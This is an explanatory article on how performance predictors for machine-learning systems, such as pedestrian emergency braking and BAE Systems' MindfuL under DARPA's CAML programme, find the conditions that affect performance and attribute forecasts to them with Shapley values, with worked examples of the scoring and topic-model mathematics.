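# Finding the conditions that drive a machine's performance, and tracing predictions back to them

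## What it means to trace a performance prediction to a condition

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. It can work well in some surroundings and badly in others, and its operators often do not know which features of the surroundings affect its performance. Researchers in robotics, computer vision and language modelling have built methods that automatically search for those features, use them to estimate whether the system will succeed on a new input, and identify which features led to the estimate. The assessed system is the machine whose performance is being examined. A condition is any property of its input or surroundings, such as darkness or a nearby wall, that may affect how well it works.

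Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is an everyday example. A camera, a radar or both scan the road, software identifies pedestrians, and the car brakes if the driver does not. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, studied nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of 2017–2020 cars with and without this equipment. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), pedestrian crash rates were 27% lower for cars with the equipment. Cicchino also had details of the light, the speed limit and the car's manoeuvre for almost 650 of the crashes. The equipped cars had 32% lower odds of a pedestrian crash in daylight and 33% lower odds under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night. She found no difference on unlit roads at night.

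### Three tasks, two models

Cicchino's result links darkness with failure across a whole fleet over several years, so a driver cannot use it to estimate whether this car will brake in time on this road tonight. That estimate requires a performance predictor, a second model that gives the probability of success before anyone knows the outcome. Attribution then divides one prediction among the conditions that went into it. If a predictor gives 90% for an average crossing and 60% for the one ahead, an attribution might assign 20 points of the 30-point drop to darkness and 10 to the car's speed. The Shapley value from game theory, a widely used rule for this division, assigns each condition its average effect over all orders in which the conditions can be added.

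Finding conditions, predicting success and attributing the prediction are separate tasks, and a method can do one well without doing another at all. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes a mobile robot with a network that learns to recognise image regions where its depth estimates tend to be wrong. A second model uses those regions to estimate the probability of each class of navigation failure. The team chose not to list the sources of failure in advance, since a collision alone can result from a textureless surface, a very small object, misread terrain or a hidden obstacle. The robot failed over 80% less often than it did with earlier planners that lacked such error prediction. However, an operator cannot learn from this design whether the robot avoids a path because of, say, glare or glass, since the first stage passes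 only unnamed image features to the second.

An attribution explains the predictor, which is a separate model from the system it assesses. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) assesses a neural network that estimates the distance to obstacles from a simulated car's camera images. Separate models take in conditions, one of which might correspond to darkness, and predict how well the network will perform. Planer and Sierchio's employer, BAE Systems, built software on this plan. *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (Avionics International, 2020) reports that the software's predictor works with the assessed system only during training. In use, it needs only the sensor data that the assessed system also receives. An attribution to darkness therefore means that darkness changed the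 predicted performance, and making the attribution doesn't involve examining the network itself for the fault.

An attribution also explains the assessed system only if the predictor is accurate and relies on the real causes of failure. The reasons behind an inaccurate forecast are not useful, and even an accurate predictor may not rely on the real causes. Suppose that darkness causes the failures, but nearly all the unlit roads in the training records were also fast roads. A predictor could then forecast well from the speed limit alone, and a faithful attribution would name the speed limit. An operator who relied on this attribution and sent the car down a slow, unlit lane might meet the same failure. This mix-up of two conditions that occur together is usually called confounding. The risk is realistic here because Cicchino also found no benefit from the braking systems on roads with limits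 of 50 mph or more.

### Where conditions come from

The oldest source of conditions is a person who knows the system. In *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection*, Allen (2021) first watched an artificial agent play a pursuit game and guessed which circumstances affected its results, then turned to conditions derived by a machine. Expert lists are easy to read, but they include only the conditions the experts thought of. For instance, the pedestrian dummies in the standard IIHS night test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a car that cannot handle reflective clothing may still pass.

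Conditions can also come from metadata, such as the light and speed limit in a police report, or from the settings of a simulator. Planer and Sierchio generated 80,000 images in a simulator under settings that included rain, snow, dusk and night. Real-world records are less complete than simulator settings, which are exact, as the drop from 1,500 crashes to 650 in Cicchino's study illustrates. In both cases, someone chose beforehand which conditions to include.

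A statistical model can instead learn conditions without labels, by grouping image features that tend to occur together or by grouping stretches of behaviour. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio grouped the behaviour of an agent that fights battles in the video game StarCraft II. At every time step, they computed several measures from the agent's internal values. One of them, confidence, is 1 − 2*J*, where *J* is the normalised entropy of the agent's choice of action. It ranges from −1, when all actions are equally likely, to 1, when the agent is certain of one. They clustered whole games on these measures, which separated situations that posed different challenges to the agent. They then used SHAP, which computes Shapley values, to find which elements of the game drove each measure. These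 attributions explain how confident or surprised the agent was, which is related to whether it won but is not the same.

Learned groups can capture a condition that nobody had listed, but they come without names. A language model given descriptions of failed inputs can propose conditions in words, such as "pedestrian pushing a pram". Even a plausible proposal is only a hypothesis until someone checks on fresh data that the assessed system performs worse where the condition applies.

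### Records and experiments

Crash records show correlations, so even after Cicchino adjusted for headlight quality and drivers' age and sex, they cannot show how much of the failure on unlit roads comes from the dark itself. Measuring that requires changing only the light. Some of her colleagues at IIHS did this on a covered track, putting eight small SUVs through the standard daytime test in full darkness. Performance generally fell enough to take a car from the top rating to the middle one with high beams, and to the lowest with low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen that used only radar, which does not need light. It did as well in the dark as by day, although its daytime result was the worst of the eight. Darkness itself therefore impairs systems that depend on a camera.

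Experiments of this kind also turn up conditions that the records do not contain. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night trials in which researchers drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult dummy, varying its clothes and the lighting of the crosswalk. A Subaru stopped in every run but one. A Honda and a Mazda hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of their runs. For the Mazda with low beams, the average reduction in speed before the dummy was as follows (lux is a unit of illumination, and 20 lux is the level that US federal guidance recommends):

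| Road lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Going from no lighting to 20 lux helped the Mazda a great deal when the dummy wore black, slightly hurt it when the dummy wore white, and made no difference with the reflective strips. The effect of lighting therefore depends on what the dummy wears. Any attribution that gives lighting a single number has averaged over cases like these, and the Shapley rule is one way to take that average.

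An experiment can show that a change caused a failure without showing how. In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published a night test of six cars. For each car, its testers found the highest speed at which the car still avoided a dummy without reflective clothing, and then changed the clothes. Every car stopped for an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest. Almost all of them failed, or reacted far too late, when the adult wore the standard reflective workwear of builders and paramedics. All six recognised a child in dark clothes, and nearly all missed a child with reflective clothes and a school bag. The child's clothes and bag changed together, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered. ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the software, a spokesman said in dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. That would fit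 the difference between vest and workwear, but it cannot be the full explanation for every car. With 20 lux of lighting, the Honda in the IIHS trials slowed by 39% for a dummy in black and did not slow for a dummy in a reflective jacket over plain black trousers.

Findings like these also go out of date. AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) reports that pedestrian braking systems avoided 60% of night-time collisions in the American motoring club's track tests, up from none in 2019. A predictor that estimated the effect of darkness from the older cars would greatly underestimate how often the newer ones avoid collisions at night.

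Interventions are much easier when the assessed system is software in a simulator. In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, Verma and Srivastava (2021) queried an agent about what happens when it carries out chosen sequences of actions. They showed that the answers are enough to derive a causal model that a lay user can read. Their result holds for settings that are deterministic, fully observable and unchanging over time, so it does not apply to most roads.

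### How to score a performance predictor

In an example with four crossings, a predictor gave probabilities of success of 0.9 and 0.6 for the two where the car then braked in time, and 0.7 and 0.2 for the two where it did not.

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that are correct. If any probability above one half counts as a forecast of success, the predictor was right three times out of four, or 75%. That figure means little without the base rate, which is how often the assessed system succeeds overall. The base rate determines how accurate a predictor would be if it always guessed the more common outcome. Here the base rate is 50%, so always guessing the same outcome would be 50% accurate, and the predictor has learned something. If a car brakes in time at 95 crossings in 100, always predicting success is 95% accurate, and a predictor with 94% accuracy does worse than that.

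The Brier score takes the probabilities themselves into account. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome,

BS = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability for input *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. The four crossings give (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04)/4 = 0.175, against 0.25 for a predictor that always answers 0.5. In general, a predictor that always answers with the success rate *b* scores *b*(1 − *b*). For the car that succeeds 95% of the time this is 0.0475, a score that looks excellent and reflects no knowledge of any condition.

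The area under the ROC curve measures how well a predictor ranks successes above failures. The curve plots the share of successes that the predictor correctly passes against the share of failures that it wrongly passes, as the cut-off for predicting success moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. The example has four pairs of a success and a failure, and only the pair with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the area is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5, as does giving every case the same forecast, whatever the base rate. The area doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Halving all four forecasts leaves it at 0.75, while the Brier score worsens from 0.175 to about 0.23.

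### The DARPA programme

Much of the early work on these questions came out of Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a military research programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in January 2019. The reason for the programme, according to DARPA's *CAML*, was that learning systems could not report to users what strategies they followed, how complete their training was, which factors might influence them or how likely they were to succeed under given conditions. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) justifies the programme on the grounds that knowing the conditions under which a system's performance will change is a first step towards making it robust.

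DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of a passenger who has to choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it tells people from objects with 90% accuracy in such weather, based on more than 1,000 attempts. The other reports 99%, based on fewer than 100. The second car is the better choice if the attempts resemble the night in question, because one error in just under 100 attempts is compatible with a true accuracy of about 94% to almost 100%, and that whole range is above 90%.

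The programme was planned as three years of research and one of demonstrations on military platforms, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019), and its systems were to discover for themselves the conditions they met in operation. It is now complete. DARPA asked its contractors to specify four kinds of measure, which *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) lists. Coverage is whether the system captures all the influences on its competence, and correctness is whether it correctly identifies the impact of each. Fidelity is how accurately it predicts its competence, and reliability is whether it keeps to the level it has stated. The contractors' definitions could differ from these. Planer and Sierchio, for example, measured correctness as the share of trials in which they predicted the network's strategy, meaning the cluster of similar internal activation patterns its response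 fell into, and a high score on that measure does not establish the impact of any condition.

The contractors also took different routes. Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, worked with two universities on a system that learns probabilistic causal models of a machine's competence. Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* presents the system as a way to tell operators how variables such as weather or terrain affect performance. In an early experiment, the team trained an agent in a small grid world with either slippery or normal floors. The agent learned to keep well clear of obstacles on the slippery floor and to take the shortest path on the normal one. Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* reports that the researchers could recover these strategies from the agent's observed paths alone. It was a fair first test because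 the team had set the floors and knew the right answer, but a world with two conditions is much simpler than the university campus where the robot was to drive. The unnamed error features of Rabiee and colleagues came out of the same contract. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020) had said the contract would produce models of how well robots perceive unfamiliar places. BAE Systems' MindfuL instead learns its conditions from a robot's camera images.

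## MindfuL: learning conditions from a robot's camera images

BAE Systems built MindfuL with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), under the DARPA programme. Julia Filiberti Allen led the project, and her doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland describes how MindfuL came to learn conditions from images. She started with a much simpler task, for which people chose the conditions by hand.

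### A pursuit game with three conditions

Allen's first experiments assessed an agent that chased a target across a simulated area 1,200 metres square. The agent won by coming within 50 metres of the target, and lost after 500 seconds or when the gap exceeded 1,200 metres. The target moved in a nearly straight line and did not try to escape, but its top speed could be as high as 8 metres per second, compared with the agent's 2. The agent had only noisy measurements of the target's position. It learned by trial and error over 30,000 games. In 5,000 further games, it caught the target more than twice as often as a simple rule that always steers towards the target's current position.

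Allen and her colleagues drew on their familiarity with the game to propose three conditions that might affect the result: the starting distance between the agent and the target, the angle between them, and the target's top speed. All three were related to the outcome. The agent usually caught slow targets that started nearby and tended to lose when it started far behind a fast one. The simple rule did about as well as the trained agent when it started in front of the target, but much worse overall. How much a condition matters therefore depends on the system being assessed as well as on the surroundings.

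Allen suggested that an agent could use the record of past games to decide whether a chase was worth starting. One difficulty is that a capture rate can be based on very few games. In her map of capture rates by distance and target speed, two squares broke the general pattern, with two and three captures, but each covered only five games. Adding more conditions would leave fewer games for each combination. Three conditions of ten bins each make 1,000 combinations, so 5,000 games would average only five per combination.

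Allen gives two reasons for having a machine derive the conditions instead. First, the approach could carry over to other tasks, whereas starting angle and target speed are no use for assessing a system that recognises obstacles. Second, a user should be able to trace predictions back to identifiable conditions. Hand-picked conditions already allow this, so the second reason applies mainly to inputs such as camera images, which can't be described in three numbers. A performance predictor could take in the image directly, but a user could then trace its forecasts only to pixels. She also thought that such a predictor would need the same set of sensors every time, whereas derived conditions could combine several sensors and still work when one dropped out.

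### From a camera image to a list of features

The second task used a simulated ground robot with a camera and a laser range-finder. The assessed system was a neural network that classified the way ahead as blocked or free from an 800-by-800-pixel image. It had the structure of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, with a new final layer. The correct answer was "blocked" if the laser detected an obstacle within six metres. The team drove the robot along roughly the same route through ten versions of the simulated world, which differed in properties such as rain, night or ground that looked like lava.

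MindfuL first reduces each image to small local features. It uses ORB, a freely available method that finds corner-like points and encodes the pattern of light and dark around each one. MindfuL divides the image into five regions and records which region each feature came from, so a corner near the ground and an identical corner in the sky count as different features. It then merges similar features into a fixed vocabulary and represents each image as a list of how many times each feature in that vocabulary appears.

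Topic models come from text analysis, where a document can likewise be treated as a collection of words in no particular order. *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Teh, Jordan and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of an article about university funding, whose words might come from the topics "education" and "finance". An article about university football might combine "education" with "sports". In MindfuL, images replace documents and features replace words, so a topic is a group of features that tend to occur in the same images. The output for each image is a topic distribution, such as 60% Topic 3, 30% Topic 8 and 10% Topic 11. The model learns both the topics and their number from the images.

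These proportions take up far less space than the image. Aviation Today (2020) reports that MindfuL cuts the storage needed for video by a factor of 40,000 or more, and that a year of video at 55 megabytes per second fits on less than 2 terabytes. The second claim is much weaker, because a year of such video is about 1,700 terabytes and fitting it into 2 terabytes takes a reduction of only about 870 times. A factor of 40,000 would leave about 43 gigabytes. Either reduction would let a robot carry a large store of past experience.

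### Guests, tables and a shared menu

The model that finds the topics is a hierarchical Dirichlet process. Its building block, the Dirichlet process, groups items without a fixed number of groups. The usual illustration is a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables, where the guests are the items and the tables are the groups. Suppose that *i* − 1 guests are already sitting down, *n*ₖ of them at table *k*. The next guest chooses a table with these probabilities:

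P(table *k*) = *n*ₖ / (α + *i* − 1)

P(new table) = α / (α + *i* − 1)

The number α is the concentration. Suppose α is 1 and there are two tables, one with three guests and the other with one. The next guest joins the larger table with probability 3/5, joins the smaller one with probability 1/5 and starts a new table with probability 1/5. Larger tables therefore tend to gain more guests. If α is 4 instead, the probabilities are 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. The number of tables keeps growing as guests arrive, but slowly. For α = 1, the expected number after *n* guests is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is only about 7.5 for 1,000 guests.

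The seating rule gives the starting probabilities. To group real features, the model multiplies each of these probabilities by the likelihood of the new feature given what is already at the table. If the likelihood is 0.01 at the table of three, 0.10 at the table of one and 0.02 at a new table, the products are in the ratio 3 to 10 to 2. The feature therefore has a 67% probability of joining the table of one, although the table of three had the highest starting probability.

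For a collection of images, the model needs a chain of restaurants, one for each image, with a shared menu. The first guest at each table orders a dish for the whole table, and this dish is the topic. If *m*ₖ of the *m* tables in the chain already serve dish *k*, the next table orders it with probability *m*ₖ/(*m* + γ) and orders a new dish with probability γ/(*m* + γ), where γ is a second concentration. With six tables serving one dish, four serving another and γ = 1, the probabilities are 6/11, 4/11 and 1/11 for a new dish. As before, the fit to the data then adjusts these probabilities.

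Teh and colleagues write the two levels as follows:

*G*₀ | γ, *H* ~ DP(γ, *H*)

*G*ⱼ | α₀, *G*₀ ~ DP(α₀, *G*₀) for each group *j*

DP stands for Dirichlet process, and the sign ~ means "is drawn from". *H* is the distribution from which possible topics are drawn, *G*₀ is the overall mix of topics in the collection, and *G*ⱼ is the mix in group *j*, here one image. The larger α₀ is, the closer each image stays to the overall mix. The upper level makes the images comparable by ensuring that they can share topics. If every image drew its topics directly from a continuous *H*, no two images would have a topic in common. *G*₀ prevents this because it puts all its weight on a list of separate topics, and every image draws from that list.

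Allen's version of the second line has one process "for each topic", whereas the standard model has one for each group. Her account of the analogy differs in the same way, with topics as the restaurants and features as the dishes. Taken literally, this does not define a topic mix for an image, which the rest of MindfuL needs. However, she also describes each image as its own mix of shared topics, as in the standard model, so probably only her wording differs and not the software.

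The number of topics depends on both the data and the two concentrations. Higher concentrations produce more topics, and the team chose the values after a series of trials on MIT's high-performance computers. The team then froze the topics so that Topic 9 means the same in a new image as in the training images, but the model therefore has to describe anything new as a mixture of old topics.

Allen argues that the method will work for any kind of input. According to her, only two of MindfuL's 14 components need much change for a new application: the topic model when the type of data is new, and the definition of strategies when the assessed system is new. But the dissertation derives conditions automatically for only one task, obstacle recognition in a simulator. The pursuit game used hand-picked conditions throughout, so the dissertation does not show that the method carries over to other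 applications.

### How familiar is a scene?

Once every image is a mix of the same topics, a program can measure how alike two images are. MindfuL's similarity calculator uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *P*(*x*) is the share of topic *x* in the new image and *Q*(*x*) is its share in a stored one. The score is 0 for identical mixes and rises as they differ. Suppose there are only two topics, wall and grass, and the new image is 80% wall and 20% grass. Against a stored image with 70% wall and 30% grass, the score is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.03. Against one with 20% wall and 80% grass, it is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln(1/4), or about 0.83.

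Unlike an ordinary distance, the score depends on which image comes first. A new image that is half wall and half grass scores 1.61 against a stored one that is 99% wall and 1% grass. Swapping the two images lowers the score to 0.64. Allen puts the new image first, which gives the higher score when the new image contains a lot of something that the stored image has very little of. This suits a search for unfamiliar surroundings.

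MindfuL compares each new image with all the stored training images and shows the user how many are similar. It also shows how often the system being assessed was right on those images. In one example, MindfuL found 8,312 similar images and described the situation as "familiar". With 10,000 stored images, a complete assessment takes just under two seconds. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* quotes BAE Systems as calling the ability to detect a new environment the baseline capability of the first release.

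Allen simulated the camera falling out of its housing on the robot to test whether the calculator could also reveal a faulty sensor. The number of similar past images dropped from about 10,000 to about 200, so the topic mix evidently changes when the view changes drastically. But Allen tested only one, severe fault, so it is unclear whether the count would also fall for a dirty lens or a slightly loose mount. An operator could not tell from the count alone whether the camera had failed or the robot had entered an unfamiliar place, although stopping would be sensible in both cases.

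A high count doesn't prove competence either. The training images may include thousands of dark walls, most of which the assessed system misjudged, so the count needs to be accompanied by the record of past successes.

All these comparisons depend on the topic mixes being sound, so Allen checked them for two properties she calls stability and consistency. Stability means that the mixes change only slightly from one video frame to the next, and she plotted the divergence between successive frames for two drives. Consistency means that the mixes vary in a similar way along the same route when only the weather or the light is different. To check this, she compared the images from all ten simulated worlds with one another. Night differed strongly from most of the other worlds. A similar cross-shaped pattern appeared for each pair of worlds, as it should if the robot passed the same objects each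 time.

Allen judged both properties by eye, and says she makes no quantitative claim that the topics capture what matters for the assessed system's competence. Both properties are also fairly easy to satisfy. A model that gave every image the same mix of topics would be perfectly stable, though the contrast between night and the other worlds shows that this model did not do that. She could easily have measured stability, for instance by dividing the average divergence between successive frames by the average divergence between randomly chosen frames. A harder test is whether a performance predictor can forecast errors from the topics.

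### Putting names to topics

Topics come without names, so the MindfuL team first tried to name them automatically. The original AlexNet assigns everyday labels to images, and one of MindfuL's components gives each topic the labels associated with it. Images from the world with the lava ground often had a high share of Topic 9, which this component labeled "volcano".

That is a good result, given that the software had no prior information about lava. However, the label describes the images in which Topic 9 is common rather than the topic itself. The features in Topic 9 might come from the texture of the ground or from an odd glow on the walls, and the label would be "volcano" in either case.

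AlexNet's labels are mostly names of things and do not cover conditions such as shadow or closeness. The team therefore labelled images with ten conditions that an expert thought might affect performance, including "dark", "shadow", "building close", "obstacle very close" and "smooth surface". This took only about 4.5 person-hours. MindfuL then passed these labels on to the topics, which Allen reports made the topics easier to relate to. But this step partly brings back the expert list that the automatic method was meant to replace, because it adds only names that an expert thought of.

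She also looked through the images in which particular topics were unusually prominent. Topics 1 and 15 were prominent in dark images, Topic 0 in images of a concrete barrier and, less certainly, Topic 19 in images with buildings close by. Topic 7 was prominent in images with unusual lighting and in views straight at a featureless wall. The images for Topic 16 varied widely, and she found nothing they had in common, although the topic was among the five that counted most in predicting the assessed system's strategy.

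Allen considers it a strength that the system can recognise such a condition by its number even when people can't interpret it. A network may well depend on regularities that people don't notice, but a topic that lumped together unrelated features would look the same to someone browsing the images. In either case, an operator who learns that Topic 16 is high doesn't know what to change. Topics 1 and 15 raise a different problem. If both stand for darkness, an attribution will divide the effect of darkness between them, and each will seem less important than darkness really is.

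In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) measured whether people could make sense of topics that three kinds of model had learned from newspaper and Wikipedia articles. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another. Eight paid online workers then tried to pick out the intruder. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, apple is easy to spot because the other words are all animals. If the topic is incoherent, people can only guess. The score is the share of workers who find the intruder.

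The correlated topic model was generally the best of the three at predicting the words of unseen articles, but its topics did worst with the workers. Chang and colleagues point out that the test may partly explain this, because the model allows topics to be related, so an intruder word may come from a topic close to the one it was added to. Even so, choosing a topic model by how well it fits the data clearly doesn't guarantee topics that people will understand.

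The hierarchical Dirichlet process was not one of the three models, and topics made of words differ from topics made of image features. But the test could easily be adapted by showing people five images with a large share of Topic 16 and one with very little, and asking them to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right one time in six. Allen's dissertation reports no test of this kind. Images would probably be harder to judge than lists of a topic's top words, because a whole camera image also includes features from other topics.

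In a later version, which Planer and Sierchio describe, BAE's researchers also gave the topic model information about the assessed network's strategies and performance during training. They report that this gave "a much more useful set of conditions", but give no figure for the improvement. The change makes sense, because topics that only summarise images need not separate the easy images from the hard ones. But better predictions do not necessarily make the topics easier to understand. Babko-Malaya, Planer and Li (2023) acknowledge in *Assigning semantic meaning to machine derived competency controlling topics* that MindfuL's conditions do not map directly onto human concepts, and that this limits the usefulness of the approach. They propose generating labels for the conditions automatically.

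## MindfuL: predicting errors and naming the conditions behind them

MindfuL uses the mix of topics in a new image to predict whether the assessed system will classify the image correctly and which strategy it will use. A strategy is a cluster of similar activation patterns inside the network. Allen wanted users to have both predictions, because a high expected success rate is less reassuring if the machine seems to reach its answers at random.

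### Strategies from activation patterns

Each unit in a neural network outputs a number, called its activation, whenever the network processes an input. Allen first clustered the activations of 702 units in the pursuit-game agent's network. At least three of about a dozen clusters contained only games that the agent won. In one of these clusters, the agent met the target head-on, and in another it followed an L-shaped path. When she clustered the agent's steering and acceleration instead, every cluster mixed wins with losses, so the activations separated the outcomes better than the actions did. However, she clustered complete games, including their endings, so these results do not yet show that activations can predict a win before the game ends.

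The obstacle classifier's second-to-last layer has 4,096 units, so each image produces 4,096 activations. The team used UMAP to reduce each image's activations to a point on a two-dimensional map, where images with similar activations usually lie close together. They then grouped the points with *k*-means, which starts with *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

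The analyst has to choose *k*, the number of groups, and often does so using the inertia, the sum of the squared distances from the points to the centres of their groups. For four points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, the inertia is 101 with one group, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four. It falls only slightly after two groups, so a graph of these values bends sharply there. Allen looked for such a bend and chose 11 groups, partly because those groups were the easiest for people to interpret.

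Nine of the 11 had a recognisable theme. One consisted of night images with very few features, and others of images with shadows, red objects or concrete barriers. Allen named one strategy "shadow detection" after looking at the images in the group, which have shadows in common and produce similar activations. That doesn't show that the network detects shadows, or that it uses them to decide whether the way is blocked. To establish that, someone would have to remove the shadows and see whether the classification changes. In practice, a strategy here is a group of images based on how the network responds to them rather than on how they look.

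Planer and Sierchio suggest using such groups to warn an operator before anything goes wrong. Suppose dark images nearly always led to strategy 1 during training, and strategy 8 occurred only in sunshine. If the network then responds to a dark image with strategy 8, it is probably mishandling the image. Unlike the strategy forecast, this check requires access to the network's activations while it is running.

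### Forecasting the strategy

The strategy predictor is a separate neural network that takes in the topic mix and outputs one of the 11 strategies. It was right for 30,561 of 48,000 images, or 64%. Allen compares this with a chance level of 11%, although a random guess among 11 strategies would be right only 9% of the time. A fairer baseline is the share of the most common strategy, which must be at least 9% and could be much higher. The training set had almost the same number of images (48,034), so the predictor may have been scored on images used to train it.

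Merging the strategies that the predictor tended to confuse into four broad groups would raise the score to about 85%, and a version with six clusters reached 73%. Part of the gain comes from having fewer options, since random guessing is right 25% of the time with four groups and 17% with six. Allen preferred the 11 strategies because a user would learn little from the broad groups about what the network was doing.

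The strategies that MindfuL recorded as true were uncertain. The UMAP map worked well for the images used to make it but placed new images poorly, and some of the new images looked to people as if they belonged to a different strategy from the recorded one. Some of the predictor's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct, and some of its apparent successes may have been wrong.

### Forecasting errors

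The performance predictor estimates whether the classifier will be right about an image. Its inputs are the topic mix and the classifier's estimate of whether the way is blocked. Allen writes at one point that the predictor used only topics, but her analysis of the inputs includes the classifier's estimate. If the predictor did use that estimate, this version of MindfuL needed the classifier's output as well as the camera images during use.

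She tested the predictor on the training images and on scenes with a different arrangement of obstacles, some of them new. The table compares its accuracy with the base rate:

| Images | Always forecasting "correct" | MindfuL |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 95.7% | 98.8% |
| New scenes | 69% | 68–69% |

The classifier was wrong on 2,083 of the 48,034 training images. Forecasting "correct" for every image would have produced the same number of errors, while MindfuL made about 580. That is a large improvement, but it was measured on images the predictor had learned from.

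In the new scenes, the classifier's accuracy fell to 69% and the predictor's fell to 68%, which Allen's summary gives as 69%. By this measure, the predictor did no better than always predicting that the classifier would succeed, which would have been right 69% of the time. That was the obvious prediction to make, because the classifier had succeeded on 96% of the training images. Allen concludes that the predictor did much better than chance because she compares its accuracy with 50%, the score expected from a coin toss.

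Accuracy can hide some useful information, however. A confusion matrix, which counts every combination of forecast and outcome, makes this visible. Take 100 new images, of which the classifier gets 69 right and 31 wrong. If the predictor warns of *x* of the errors and also gives *y* false alarms, it makes 69 + *x* − *y* correct forecasts. An accuracy of 68% therefore means that there is one more false alarm than there are justified warnings. This is one such matrix:

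| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "correct" | 53 | 16 |
| Forecast "incorrect" | 16 | 15 |

Here 15 of the 31 warnings are justified, or 48%, compared with an error rate of 31% over all the images. A predictor whose only warning was false would also score 68%. So unless MindfuL hardly ever gave warnings, roughly half of them were justified, and an image with a warning was more likely than average to produce an error. Whether such warnings are useful depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with a collision.

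The fall in accuracy is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system is trained on and the data it is used on. The predictor was trained on only 2,083 failures, all from the same ten simulated worlds. Some of the failures in the new scenes probably had causes that did not occur in those worlds, and MindfuL could describe a new obstacle only as a mixture of old topics. Its count of similar past images was designed for unfamiliar surroundings, so a good test would be to check whether the count dropped in the new scenes and whether the classifier did worst where it dropped most.

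### The Shapley value

To name the conditions behind a forecast, MindfuL uses the Shapley value. The rule originally divided the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. For a forecast, the conditions are the players, and the amount to be divided is the difference between the forecast and a starting value. The credit for condition *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)],

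where *p* is the number of conditions and the sum covers every set *S* of conditions that leaves out *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the forecast when only the conditions in *S* are present, so the second bracket is the change when *j* joins them. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*.

Suppose that a predictor puts a classifier's error rate at 10% on a light, dry road, 30% in the dark, 15% in the wet and 60% when it is both dark and wet. There are two orders in which to add the conditions, and each counts for half:

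| Order | Added by darkness | Added by wetness |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Wetness first | 60 − 15 = 45 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 32.5 | 17.5 |

Darkness alone adds 20 percentage points and wetness alone adds 5. The other 25 points of the 50-point rise appear only when the two occur together. The rule splits those equally, so darkness gets 32.5 points in total and wetness gets 17.5.

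A condition's credit can differ from the improvement gained by removing that condition. Lighting the dark, wet road would cut the error rate from 60% to 15%, a reduction of 45 points, although darkness has a credit of only 32.5. Drying the road instead would cut the error rate by 30 points, although wetness has a credit of only 17.5. An operator deciding what to change needs these reductions, which the attribution alone does not provide.

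MindfuL calculates the credits with SHAP, which adapts the rule to trained models. A road can be dry, but there is no natural way to remove a topic from an image, so SHAP treats a condition as absent by averaging the forecast over the values the condition takes in other images. It starts from the average forecast over many images. In the example, suppose half of all images are dark and half are wet, independently of each other. The average forecast is then 28.75%. If only darkness is known, the forecast is the average of 30% and 60%, or 45%. If only wetness is known, it is 37.5%. For the dark, wet road, adding darkness first raises the forecast by 16.25 points and adding it second raises it by 22.5, so darkness gets the average, about 19.4 points. Wetness gets about 11.9. These credits are smaller than before, for the same road and predictor, because the comparison is with an average road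 rather than a light, dry one.

For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, an input's credit is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The calculation is harder for other models because twenty topics can form more than a million sets, so SHAP software relies on shortcuts and approximations.

Topics also pose a problem for SHAP because their shares in an image always add up to 100%. Suppose an image is 60% Topic 3, 30% Topic 8 and 10% Topic 11. If SHAP replaces only the share of Topic 3, using 5% from another image, the shares add up to 45%. No image has such a mix, so the predictor was not trained to forecast for it, but SHAP still uses that forecast to calculate the credits.

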